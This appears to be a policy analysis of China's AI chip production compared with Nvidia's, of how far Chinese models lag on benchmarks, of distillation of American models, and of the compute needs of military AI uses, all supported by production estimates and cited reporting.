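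As a result, Huawei's new chip, the 950, has a lower rated speed than the older 910C, at about 0.5 of an H100 compared with about 0.77. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire (2025) of the Council on Foreign Relations notes the same decline in Huawei's published roadmap and suggests that TSMC may have made most or all of the earlier Ascend dies, which Huawei obtained illicitly.

Nvidia's B300 does nearly seven times as much 4-bit arithmetic as Huawei's Ascend 950. Based on the companies' roadmaps, Epoch AI and McGuire both project that the gap between their best chips will be about 17-fold by 2027. Huawei plans to double performance with each generation, but Nvidia is improving at least as quickly. Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to remain three to four years behind until at least 2030.

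The gap is smaller in memory speed. The 950DT, the better version of the new chip, reads its memory half as fast as the B300. It probably cost about half as much before a recent price increase, so a buyer who cares mainly about inference may have got similar value for money from either chip.

### Fabrication without the most advanced machines

Foundries print circuits onto silicon with light. The finest patterns require extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which export controls keep out of China. SMIC uses older deep-ultraviolet machines and builds up each fine pattern from several coarser exposures. The extra steps add cost, slow production and create more chances for error. Blablová and Rahman (2025), in *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, estimate that less than 50% of SMIC's chips are usable, compared with 90% of TSMC's.

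SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimeter, while TSMC's process for Nvidia's Rubin chips fits 224 million. Epoch AI expects TSMC to keep this twofold advantage through 2030, because SMIC is unlikely to get past the equivalent of a 5-nanometer process without EUV lithography.

Huawei plans to quadruple performance between the Ascend 950 and the Ascend 970, which is due in late 2028. SMIC's next process should raise transistor density by only about 20%, so most of the gain has to come from larger dies or more dies in each package. Both changes make manufacturing harder, and a single failure in a larger package wastes more silicon and memory.

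For now, SMIC can make more processors than Huawei can use. The research firm SemiAnalysis conservatively estimated SMIC's advanced capacity at 60,000 wafers a month in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. If SMIC gave all of that capacity to Huawei, SMIC could produce tens of millions of Ascend dies a year, but Huawei would have far too little memory to go with them.

### Memory, the bottleneck

Manufacturers make HBM by stacking memory dies on a base die, which routes signals in and out, and joining them with dense vertical connections. *How Far Can Chinese HBM Go?* (Zakaria, 2025) explains that China faces separate obstacles with the memory dies, the base die and the packaging. ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), China's largest maker of memory chips, is trying to overcome all three at once.

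CXMT has begun trial production of HBM3E, one generation behind the best memory now in mass production, and could make it in volume in 2027, according to Tom's Hardware's *CXMT reportedly begins risk production of HBM3E memory*. But only 20% to 30% of its output is usable, compared with about 70% at the South Korean leader SK Hynix, according to a Reuters story summarized in ServerNews' *Китайская CXMT начнёт производство передовой памяти HBM3E*. Downing (2026) reported in *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* that no Chinese company was yet making HBM in volume in late November 2026.

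Huawei has relied on foreign high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Chinese companies bought more than 10 million HBM stacks before the United States restricted sales in December 2024, enough for one to two million Ascend chips. Epoch AI expects that stockpile to run out in 2026. Huawei has also designed around the shortage by giving the 950PR, one version of its new chip, slower memory that is probably not HBM. It intends the 950PR for the first stage of inference, in which the model processes the user's prompt. That stage needs a lot of arithmetic but less memory speed than generating the answer.

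### The sum for 2026

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026. It reached this number by working out how many chips each source of memory could support. The conversion in the last column uses the values given above, 0.5 H100e for a 950 and 0.77 for a 910C:

| Chip | Source of memory | Units | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 | 380,000 |
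| Ascend 910C | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled | 430,000 | 330,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 40,000 |
| Total | | 1.5 million | 870,000 |

Apart from rounding, this matches Epoch AI's total of 880,000 H100e. Nvidia's 5.9 million chips come to 23 million H100e, so Huawei's output is 3.8% of Nvidia's. Nvidia makes about four times as many chips, and each is between six and seven times as powerful, so it produces about 26 times as much computing power. At the end of Epoch AI's range most favorable to Huawei, Huawei's output would be 6% of Nvidia's.

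Huawei accounts for about 80% of Chinese production, so China as a whole should make about 1.1 million H100e in 2026. Nvidia's total is only a rough guide to the US total, because it includes chips sold outside the United States and leaves out those that Google and Amazon design for themselves.

New production on this scale quickly reduces China's share of the world's compute. Nvidia's 2026 output alone exceeds the 20 million H100e that ChinaTalk took as the world total. If China added only its own production and everyone else added only Nvidia's, the share inside China would fall from 9% to under 7% in a year. Smuggling and licensed imports would offset part of that decline.

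The Chinese HBM estimate is the least certain in the table. Epoch AI's model assumes that CXMT would be using 30,000 wafers a month for HBM by the end of 2026, which is hard to reconcile with Downing's report that nobody in China makes it in volume. Huawei sells the 950DT with own-brand memory and hasn't said who makes the memory. If those 240,000 chips aren't made, Huawei's share drops to 3.3%.

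### Why the share could fall to 1% by 2028

Epoch AI forecasts that Huawei's share could be around 1% in 2028 if it has only Chinese HBM. With only Chinese HBM, its 2026 share would be about 0.5%, so the share would double by 2028. The 4% figure for 2026 is higher because it also includes stockpiled, smuggled and slower memory.

Epoch AI breaks the gap into two factors:

**compute gap = gap in usable HBM × gap in compute per gigabyte of HBM**

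In 2026 Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM as Chinese factories can supply to Huawei, and its chips do 2.7 times as much arithmetic per gigabyte, so it can make almost 200 times as much AI compute as Huawei can with that supply. By 2028 the HBM ratio should fall to 11, because CXMT is expanding its HBM lines and wasting less of their output. But the ratio of arithmetic per gigabyte should grow to about 9 as Nvidia moves to much more powerful chips. Nvidia would then make nearly 100 million H100e, about 100 times Huawei's 1 million or so.

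Huawei compares better with Nvidia on memory speed, which matters more for inference. On this measure, its output using Chinese HBM rises from 1.4% of Nvidia's in 2026 to 3.2% in 2028.

Smuggling in high-bandwidth memory (HBM) would raise Huawei's output, but not close to Nvidia's level. If Huawei smuggled in ten times as much HBM as Chinese factories supplied in 2028, at a cost of more than $40 billion, its output would still be only about 11% of Nvidia's.

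Leaving out chips with slower memory is the more questionable assumption, since they make up half of Huawei's chips in 2026. Epoch AI saw no sign in Huawei's roadmap that this would continue. But in September, Huawei announced a 960PR for the third quarter of 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei speeds up launch of new AI chip to take on Nvidia*. The name suggests that it succeeds the 950PR, and it may also use slower memory. If Huawei made two million of them in 2028, at about 1 H100e each, its output would triple and its share would reach roughly 3%.

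McGuire reached a similar forecast using reported production targets instead of memory supply. Even if Huawei made 4 million chips in 2027, well above public estimates, it would produce about 2% as much compute as Nvidia. McGuire's median case is 1%. The two forecasts share some inputs, especially the companies' roadmaps, and McGuire advocates export controls. Still, even if the forecasts were off by a factor of two or three, Huawei would produce only a small fraction of Nvidia's compute.

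### What changes around 2030

Memory should limit Huawei less by the end of the decade. Epoch AI considers an optimistic case in which Chinese factories process 2 million memory wafers a month by the end of 2030 and use 30% of them for HBM, which would be 18 times the HBM capacity of late 2026. Huawei could then make 12 million to 18 million H100e a year. That is 12% to 18% of what Nvidia is likely to make in 2028, though Nvidia will presumably have grown by 2030. The calculation is rough because it relies on guesses about a chip whose specifications Huawei hasn't published.

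The weakness of each chip would then matter more than the number of chips. Huawei plans to address this with LogicFolding, which stacks one logic die on top of another to fit more transistors into the same area. It is starting with phone chips in 2026 and plans to use the technique in its Ascend line in 2030. It hopes to match the transistor density of a 1.4-nanometer process in 2031, although the stacked chips would use more power and cost more.

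Phone chips are much easier to stack than large AI chips. If 70% of 137-square-millimeter phone dies are usable, then at the same defect density only about 12% of 800-square-millimeter AI dies are. A two-layer stack needs two good dies, so about half of phone stacks would work (0.7 × 0.7), compared with 1% to 2% of AI stacks. Large AI chips also produce far more heat. Huawei benefits from China's strong packaging industry, and export controls don't cover most of the machines that bond dies together. But Nvidia reportedly plans to stack logic in 2028, two years earlier, on a much denser process.

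### The case for faster catch-up

Training one strong model takes only a fraction of a country's chips, provided they work well together, and Chinese companies have made real progress on this. In June 2026 the delivery company Meituan announced that it had trained a model called LongCat 2.0 on more than 50,000 Chinese chips. Cunningham (2026), in *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims*, checked whether this was plausible, using a standard approximation:

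**training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens**

LongCat has 1.6 trillion parameters but uses only about 48 billion of them for each token. Training it on 35 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 48 billion × 35 trillion, or 10²⁵, operations. Fifty thousand chips similar to Huawei's older Ascend 910B could do this in about 33 days, allowing for idle time and failures. Cunningham concludes that the claim is feasible, though Meituan hasn't published how long the run took or how efficiently it used the chips.

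Cunningham estimates that 50,000 to 100,000 Ascend 950-class chips, available for much of a year, could support the development of a model on the scale of Moonshot's Kimi K3. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make about 320,000 950DT chips in 2026, enough for three to six such projects if the chips were used for nothing else. Cunningham considers China close to "practical self-sufficiency" in AI hardware, though with a substantial loss of efficiency. This is compatible with Epoch AI's forecast of total output.

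Most leading Chinese developers still prefer Nvidia for training. Nvidia's software is more mature, and Cunningham estimates that its GB300 does eight to ten times as much training work as an Ascend chip, but about three times as much inference. DeepSeek tried to train a model called R2 on Ascend chips but couldn't complete a run, even with Huawei's engineers there to help, and went back to Nvidia. Huawei told The Straits Times that DeepSeek used Huawei chips for some of the training of its V4 model, released in April 2026 (*DeepSeek unveils new AI model tailored for Huawei chips*). Neither company has shown that the chips were used for pre-training, the first and most expensive stage.

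The next test is DeepSeek V5, which DeepSeek plans to train in 2027 with the Ascend 950 as its core hardware, according to *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027* (Li, 2026). The plan may change, since *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (TechNode, 2026) traces it to industry sources quoted in a Chinese newspaper. DeepSeek's largest known order, for at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs, is mainly for running models rather than training them, according to Outlook Business.

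Huawei also tries to make up for weak chips by connecting more of them. It planned to ship a system of 8,192 chips at the end of 2026, and its largest designs can link up to 1 million, according to The Indian Express' *China’s Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips*. Nvidia's standard rack has only 72, but each can exchange data with any other at full speed. In Huawei's systems, distant chips share connections that can become congested, so performance depends heavily on software that keeps related work close together. Huawei hasn't published measurements showing how well this works. Bigger clusters also don't increase the supply of chips, and a million Ascend 950s would take two-thirds of Huawei's 2026 production.

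New factories will increase the supply. SMIC aims to raise its most advanced production to 100,000 wafers a month within two years and to 500,000 by 2030, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026), and Huawei is adding two plants of its own. CXMT raised 66.6 billion yuan, about $10 billion, in a July share sale. Morgan Stanley expects it to process 500,000 wafers a month by 2028, about 15% of the world's capacity for ordinary memory and HBM combined, according to The Korea Times' *China's memory makers are catching up. What happens when they do?* (2026).

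Epoch AI's forecast already includes much of this growth. Epoch expects CXMT to use 100,000 wafers a month for HBM by the end of 2028, or a fifth of Morgan Stanley's total. If CXMT used two-fifths instead, Huawei's output from Chinese HBM could roughly double, to about 2% of Nvidia's. CXMT has little commercial reason to do so while ordinary memory is so profitable. Its net profit in the third quarter of 2026 was 46% of its revenue. But the Chinese government could push it to make more HBM anyway.

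China's clearest advantage is electricity. China generates more than twice as much as the United States and has been adding supply faster. McGuire lists power generation among the areas in which China equals or surpasses the United States. Cheap power makes inefficient chips more tolerable and lets China build data centers before it has the chips to fill them. Inner Mongolia plans to expand its computing capacity more than tenfold, and Trivium China (2026) believes the plan doesn't rely on Nvidia chips.

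But electricity can't make up for missing chips. At Horinger's rate of about 2.1 kilowatts per H100e, Huawei's entire 2026 output would need less than 2 gigawatts, a tiny fraction of what China generates. Power would narrow the compute gap mainly if American companies ran short of electricity and had to leave chips idle.

### What would show that the forecast is wrong

Epoch AI's forecast depends on a few quantities that outsiders can at least partly observe:

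| What to watch | Epoch AI's assumption or forecast | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| CXMT's wafers for HBM | 55,000 a month at the end of 2027 | Well over 100,000 |
| Huawei's output from Chinese HBM in 2028 | About 1 million H100e | Several million |
| SMIC's best process before 2030 | Equivalent to 5 nanometers | Mass production of denser chips |
| First Ascend with stacked logic | 2030 | 2028 or 2029 |

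The earliest evidence will probably come from memory chips. A teardown of the 950DT could show who makes its HBM. If the maker is Chinese and the 950DT ships in large numbers, Epoch AI has underestimated China's factories. Huawei recently raised the price of the 950DT by 60% and blamed tight component supplies, which fits the forecast of a shortage. A sharp fall in price while demand stayed strong would be evidence against that forecast.

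A Chinese EUV machine would undermine the longer-term forecast the most. CSIS reported that Huawei was testing a prototype and aimed to mass-produce chips with it by 2027, whereas Epoch AI doesn't expect Chinese machines to matter until after 2030. A successful DeepSeek V5 would show that Huawei's software had improved, but it would be weak evidence of how many chips Huawei can make.

Satellite images can help check the forecast without relying on company announcements. Epoch AI expects a Horinger building designed for 100,000 Ascend 950s to open in February 2028. If that building and others like it filled up a year early, Huawei must be getting more memory than the model allows. The forecast could also be wrong because of Nvidia, which has reportedly delayed some of its largest Rubin Ultra systems to 2028. Further delays would raise Huawei's share even if Huawei made no more chips than expected.

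## How far behind are Chinese models, and why not further?

Most measurements from 2026 put the best Chinese models between four and eight months behind the best American ones. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) into one capabilities index. On that index, Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months, and an American company has always led.

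Seven months is a short lag for a country with roughly a tenth of the world's AI compute. Chinese developers have kept it short by using compute efficiently, obtaining foreign chips and training on the outputs of American models. In the autumn of 2026, American companies and officials made those chips and outputs harder to get.

### The lag in months

The US government's estimates come from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small testing office in the Commerce Department. CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April, and its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) covers a later model from Zhipu, also known as Z.ai. NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* reports a separate estimate by Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), and Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports one by Mozilla, the nonprofit behind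 the Firefox browser. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* covers only hacking skills, using Epoch AI's cyber index.

| Measured by | Period or date | What was compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Since 2023 | Best Chinese and best US models | 7 months on average |
| Epoch AI | Since January 2026 | Best open-weight and best closed models | 4 months on average |
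| CAISI | May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, five subjects | About 8 months |
| CAISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2, overall | About 6 months |
| CAISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2, cyber | About 4 months |
| UK AISI | July 2026 | Leading Chinese open-weight models | 4 to 7 months |
| Mozilla | September 2026 | Best open-weight models, by length of task | 4.4 months |
| Barry | 2026 | GLM-5.3, cyber only | 6 to 7 months |

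Several of these estimates compare open-weight models with closed ones. They are still quite informative about how far behind China is, because Chinese companies make the strongest open-weight models.

The estimated lag in months depends on how it is calculated from the scores. Epoch AI found that open-weight models were on average four months and 8 index points behind. But it also found that the frontier has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that rate 8 points would take seven months. The two methods disagree because the frontier moves in jumps. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, for example, scored 151.6 in April 2026, about 8 points below a model that OpenAI released three days later. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had passed 151.6 the previous November, which puts Kimi K2.6 five months behind. Dividing the gap in points by the yearly trend instead gives between six and seven months.

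Mozilla's estimate uses data from the nonprofit METR, which measures how long a task can take a person before a model's success rate on it falls to 50%. Mozilla calculated that this task length doubles every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If both trends continued, open models would catch up in about 11 months. Mozilla advocates open models. Later scores show little sign that open models are catching up this way.

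CAISI is unlikely to publish a newer figure soon. It has stopped publishing its research, and it now has a new name and no permanent leader, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026).

### How CAISI's scale works

CAISI borrowed its method, item response theory, from the scoring of exams. It treats each model as a student and each task as an exam question, then finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit the pattern of right and wrong answers. The odds of success, meaning the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, depend only on the difference between the two:

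**odds of success = 10^((ability − difficulty) / 400)**

An extra 400 points of ability therefore multiplies the odds by 10, and an extra 200 points multiplies them by the square root of 10, or about three.

CAISI scored DeepSeek V4 Pro at 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 1,260. The 460-point gap means that GPT-5.5's odds of solving a task should be about 14 times DeepSeek's. If DeepSeek solves a task half the time, its odds are 1 to 1, so GPT-5.5's should be about 14 to 1, or a 93% chance. If DeepSeek solves a task 10% of the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it 61% of the time.

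CAISI estimated the lag by looking for American models about as capable as DeepSeek V4 Pro. The match was GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier. DeepSeek's own published results suggested a lag of only two months.

### How a 3% gap can also be an eight-month lag

Bloomberg Intelligence, a research firm, reported in October 2026 that Chinese models were 3% behind US models, down from 15% earlier in the year. The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) attributes the figure to LiveBench, a public leaderboard on which DeepSeek's best model scored 81.1 and Anthropic's scored 83.4.

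The gap between two models' percentage scores can be small even when the lag is long, if few of the questions separate them. Suppose a test has 100 questions and the leader is 460 points ahead of the follower on CAISI's capability scale, the same gap as between GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. The follower answers 99% of the easy questions correctly and half of the hard ones. Neither model can answer the remaining 16, perhaps because they are far too difficult or the answer key is wrong.

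| Questions | Number | Follower's correct answers | Leader's correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 80 | 79.2 | 79.9 |
| Hard | 4 | 2.0 | 3.7 |
| Out of reach | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| Total, rounded | 100 | 81.2 | 83.7 |

The follower scores 3% less than the leader, even though its odds on any solvable question are 14 times worse. Only four questions can distinguish the models, so this test is nearly saturated, although neither model is close to 100%. LiveBench may have a different mix of questions, and DeepSeek may have been close to the frontier on the skills LiveBench tests. But a 3% gap is compatible with an eight-month lag, and we can't convert the gap into months without knowing how hard the questions are.

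The choice of test questions can also make the gap look much larger. In late November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 on an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis, and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat*. At the start of September, Mozilla had found open models only three points behind on the same index. Stronger American models account for some of the change, but Artificial Analysis had also revised its index between those dates, partly by adding tests on which Chinese models do worse. Nobody has published how much each contributed.

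### Are CAISI's tests fair?

Part of the disagreement between CAISI and DeepSeek comes from tests that outsiders can't inspect. CAISI built one of these tests, PortBench, and keeps its tasks private. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* suggests that CAISI probably has a political agenda, and notes that its chart showed a widening gap while the Artificial Analysis index showed a steady one. CAISI belongs to the department that writes the export controls. It isn't clear which result that department would prefer, since a long lag would suggest that the controls work and a short one would help justify tighter rules.

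An important advantage of private tests is that developers can't train on the questions. CAISI also chose its tests before seeing the results, and it reproduced DeepSeek's published score on one science test to check that it was running the model properly. It later found a gap of about six months for GLM-5.2, which doesn't suggest that it is exaggerating a growing gap.

The wide gaps aren't confined to private tests either. These are some of CAISI's results from July, in percent:

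| Test | Task | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMT 2025 (public) | High school competition math | 97.8 | 98.7 | 95.0 |
| GPQA Diamond (public) | Graduate-level science questions | 91.4 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (public) | Fixing bugs in real software | 75.3 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
| PortBench (private) | Rewriting programs in another language | 41.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
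| ExploitBench (public) | Exploiting flaws in browser software | 21.4 | 40.7 | 57.2 |

The math test is saturated, so it is almost no help in judging who is ahead. On ExploitBench, which researchers at Carnegie Mellon University created, GLM-5.2 scored about half as much as GPT-5.5. A stronger objection to CAISI's overall figure for the lag is that it depends on the agency's choice to give equal weight to cyber, software, science, math and abstract reasoning.

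The gap between Chinese and American models varies by subject. Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July, ranked third on the Artificial Analysis index and beat every American model at designing web pages, according to scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, concluded that China had caught up, according to Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*.

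The cyber results that followed a week later were much weaker, and they matter more than a web design leaderboard to a military interested in cyber operations. In UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), Kimi K3 never gained the ability to run its own code on the target in 41 ExploitBench tasks, while the best American models did so in 20 on average. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, against 28.5 for the American models. It completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, so it has some of the skill but can't apply it reliably.

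Developers can also train models for specific benchmarks, and many laboratories buy data for the ones they are behind on, according to Interconnects' *GLM-5.3*. The newsletter considers GLM-5.3's scores genuine but thinks the model is probably narrower than its American rivals. If so, the lag is longer on work that no benchmark covers than on the benchmarks themselves. American laboratories buy such data too, which offsets some of the bias.

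Most public comparisons leave out models that companies have built but not released. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected organizations in April 2026 and released a model of the same class to the public in June. A comparison based on public releases would date that level of capability two months late and understate the American lead by the same amount. Chinese companies may also have unreleased models, which outsiders can't measure.

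### Why a tenfold compute gap costs only months

A country with a tenth of the compute doesn't need ten times as long to build an equal model. Each year its developers get more chips and better algorithms, and both raise its effective compute, meaning compute adjusted for how efficiently the algorithms use it. If effective compute grows by the same factor every year, the time needed to make up a gap is:

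**lag in years = log(compute gap) / log(yearly growth factor)**

If the follower's effective compute grows tenfold a year, a tenfold gap produces a lag of 12 months and a hundredfold gap produces a lag of 24 months. The leader needs ten times as many chips to gain one more year, so even large changes in the compute gap may move the lag by only a few months.

But a seven-month lag is shorter than this simple model predicts. To make up a tenfold gap in seven months, a follower's effective compute would have to grow about fiftyfold a year. Either the gap that matters is smaller than tenfold, or Chinese developers get help that doesn't show up in their own compute, and probably both are true. The gap between the best training runs can be well below tenfold because a Chinese laboratory can concentrate its chips on one strong model and serve fewer users.

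Chinese developers have also trained good models with little compute. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot used 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations to train Kimi K2.5, about one-eleventh of its estimate for GPT-5. Kimi K2.5 came out less than six months after GPT-5 and scored 148 on the index, against GPT-5's 150. It also scored slightly higher than xAI's Grok 4, which may have taken 86 times as many operations. Epoch AI labels its figures for the two American models speculative, but the differences are so large that even sizable errors would not eliminate them.

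One source of this efficiency is model design. Z.ai says a new design lets its 750-billion-parameter GLM-5.4 match models three or four times its size. Chinese models can also cost less to run. DeepSeek V4 Pro cost less than the most comparable American model on five of the seven tests for which CAISI compared costs.

American laboratories can adopt many of the same methods, because DeepSeek and others publish them. But open publication helps the follower more, since it can skip failed experiments and spend its limited compute on approaches that already work. Both countries also train on much the same text. Qian points out in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that Chinese accounts for only about 1.1% of web content, so Chinese laboratories start from a mostly Western internet.

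China has enough skilled researchers to use these methods well, although Qian doubts that talent gives it an advantage. Of 100 Chinese-born AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still did in 2025. Chinese laboratories pay about an eighth as much as American ones, and their shortage of chips means researchers can try fewer new ideas. DeepSeek had a twentieth of Anthropic's staff at the end of 2025. A small team with good engineering can follow closely, but it can explore fewer untried ideas.

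Chinese developers use foreign chips, which makes the effective gap smaller than Chinese chip production would imply. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) reports that Moonshot rents the compute it trains on and prefers providers outside China. In *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (VOA, 2026), Paul Triolo of the consulting firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge says that Alibaba also relies heavily on Nvidia chips abroad, while other developers combine Nvidia and Chinese hardware. The short lag of recent years is therefore partly due to American chips, and doesn't show what China could do with only its own.

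### Distillation

Distillation lets a developer benefit from compute that someone else has paid for. The developer sends a strong "teacher" model many questions or tasks and collects its answers, often including the reasoning or the code. It throws out the bad answers and trains its own "student" model on the rest. The student can learn from worked solutions, which takes far less compute than finding them by trial and error. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the attraction was getting repeated use out of one expensive query.

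Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, job notices and other documents and found that the practice had spread from universities to ordinary industrial use. Khaleej Times' *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) gives several examples. In 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, had another OpenAI model translate them, and used the resulting 10,750 examples to further train an Alibaba model. Alibaba researchers later used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to produce training material in other languages. In February 2026, a team from Shanghai Jiao Tong and Meituan used plans generated by GPT-4o to teach a smaller model how to coordinate several AI agents.

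These documents show that distillation is common in China, but not how much it contributes to the best Chinese models. The examples are fairly small and mostly use older American models. The evidence of larger efforts comes from the American companies. Anthropic said in September that it had linked nearly 200 million exchanges with its Claude models to suspected distillation by Chinese developers, including Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai. OpenAI said it had stopped an attempt to extract its models' hidden reasoning and had linked some of the activity to people associated with Moonshot.

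A US official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason for the narrower gap. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) similarly found that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities taken from American models. Moonshot rejects this explanation for Kimi K3 and credits changes to the model's architecture. Two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters that distillation was one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

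Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique when American officials raised it at a meeting in Chengdu in July. They said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft but made no firm commitment. They have a point, since distillation isn't illegal and developers elsewhere use it too. But OpenAI and Anthropic restrict using their models' answers to build competing models, and covertly collecting millions of answers is hard to call ordinary use. Chinese developers have asked their own government what kinds of distillation are acceptable, according to one person familiar with the discussions.

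Distillation saves followers effort at the stage where the leaders now spend the most compute. This stage, post-training, follows pretraining and improves a model at specific tasks. SemiAnalysis estimates, in figures that Qian cites, that post-training will take up 55% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined compute by late 2026, up from about 5% in early 2024. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that blocking distillation mainly affects post-training, whereas limits on rented compute affect the large pretraining runs behind new flagship models.

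Distillation doesn't give a student model all of its teacher's abilities, and the developer still needs a strong pretrained model and the chips to build it. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain Kimi K3's weakness at hacking. One plausible reason is that the public versions of American models have safeguards against helping with cyberattacks, so anyone collecting their answers would get few good examples to copy. Distillation also can't remove the lag, because the teacher model has to exist first. The Shanghai researchers themselves warned that relying on distillation too much would leave developers dependent on other people's breakthroughs.

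### Will the lag grow to nine months?

Tom's Hardware expects the lag of three to six months to grow to as much as nine because of the November chip rule and stronger defenses against distillation. The article doesn't explain the nine-month figure, so it is better treated as an informed guess.

Chinese companies' own schedules offer some evidence that distillation and overseas compute help them keep up. A person familiar with Z.ai's delayed flagship, the roughly 3-trillion-parameter GLM-5.5, told Reuters that better safeguards against distillation partly caused the delay. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to 12 or more if it loses all its overseas compute. In that case, its next flagship, Kimi K4, might not appear until around mid-2027.

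Less frequent releases lengthen the average lag even if each new model is as close to the frontier as before. The newest model is three months old on average when releases come every six months, and six months old when they come every 12. Moving from the shorter interval to the longer one would therefore increase a six-month average lag to nine months.

That calculation assumes that every leading Chinese developer will slow down as much as Moonshot expects to. Moonshot is unusually exposed, but it is already looking for compute in Europe and plans to approach Chinese chipmakers. Z.ai and DeepSeek have been working with Huawei, and Triolo calls 2027 "a critical year" for learning whether Chinese hardware can sustain long training runs. The national lag depends on the best Chinese model, so one developer that stayed on schedule could keep the lag well below nine months.

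## How much compute does military AI need?

A military needs far fewer chips to use AI than a company needs to build it. One server with eight AI chips can run a language model for a whole headquarters, and a drone can recognize targets with a single small processor. China's chip shortage therefore can't stop the PLA from fielding most kinds of AI. It mainly hurts the PLA by slowing the Chinese companies whose models the PLA adopts.

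### From one processor to tens of thousands of chips

No military publishes how much compute it uses, so the sizes below are rough:

| Military use | Hardware needed | Can China's chip shortage prevent it? |
|---|---|---|
| Recognizing targets from a drone or vehicle | One small processor on board | No |
| Running a language model on an isolated network | One eight-chip server, or several for the largest models | No |
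| Simulations and weapons research | One server to several hundred | Probably not, but it can cause delays |
| Running thousands of AI agents on intelligence or cyber work | Hundreds to thousands of chips | Probably not |
| Running a million agents | Hundreds of thousands of chips | Possibly |
| Training a frontier model | Tens of thousands of chips | No, but it delays each new model |

Recognition software can be small because it does one narrow job. Bresnick (2026) notes in *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions* that many computer vision applications don't need advanced chips. Some Chinese suppliers already use domestic chips. For example, Landship, which puts AI into military vehicles, advertised a target-recognition system built on Huawei chips, according to NDTV's *Robot Dogs, AI Drone Swarms*.

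Simulations vary much more in size. The largest contract in WireScreen's *PLA Has Been Acquiring America's Most Advanced AI Chips* (2026), a study of Chinese procurement records, was for a cluster of 474 linked computers at the PLA's National University of Defense Technology. It cost about $55 million, or $116,000 per computer. Eight H100s alone would have cost about $270,000 at their launch price, so the average computer in the cluster probably had fewer or weaker chips. Another PLA unit wanted to rent 10 million core hours on a supercomputer, equal to running about 1,100 processor cores nonstop for a year.

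### What one server can do

In January 2025, the logistics department of China's Central Military Commission announced plans to buy a server with eight H100s, each with 80 gigabytes of memory, according to Exovera's *China's Procurement of Restricted NVIDIA AI Chips*. McFaul and Bresnick report in *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* that in May 2025 a PLA laboratory asked for 16 H100s for research using two open-weight models, DeepSeek-70B and Alibaba's Qwen-32B, which have 70 billion and 32 billion parameters.

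Memory largely determines how many people could use DeepSeek-70B on one of these servers at the same time:

1. The server has 8 × 80 = 640 gigabytes of memory. The model's 70 billion weights take up two bytes each, or 140 gigabytes, which leaves 500.
2. The remaining memory holds the text that the model is working on. DeepSeek-70B's published design needs about a third of a megabyte per token, so there is room for about 1.5 million tokens.
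3. If each user's question, documents and answer add up to 5,000 tokens, the server can handle 300 users at once. If each agent has to keep track of 50,000 tokens, it can run 30 agents.
4. To produce everyone's next token, the chips have to read all 640 gigabytes once. Eight H100s can read about 27,000 gigabytes a second, so each user gets at most 42 tokens a second. Even half that speed is faster than most people read.

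People spend much of their time reading and thinking, so the server can support more staff than it can answer at once. If each person waits for the model a tenth of the time, a server that handles 300 users at once can support a staff of about 3,000. Longer documents would reduce that number quickly.

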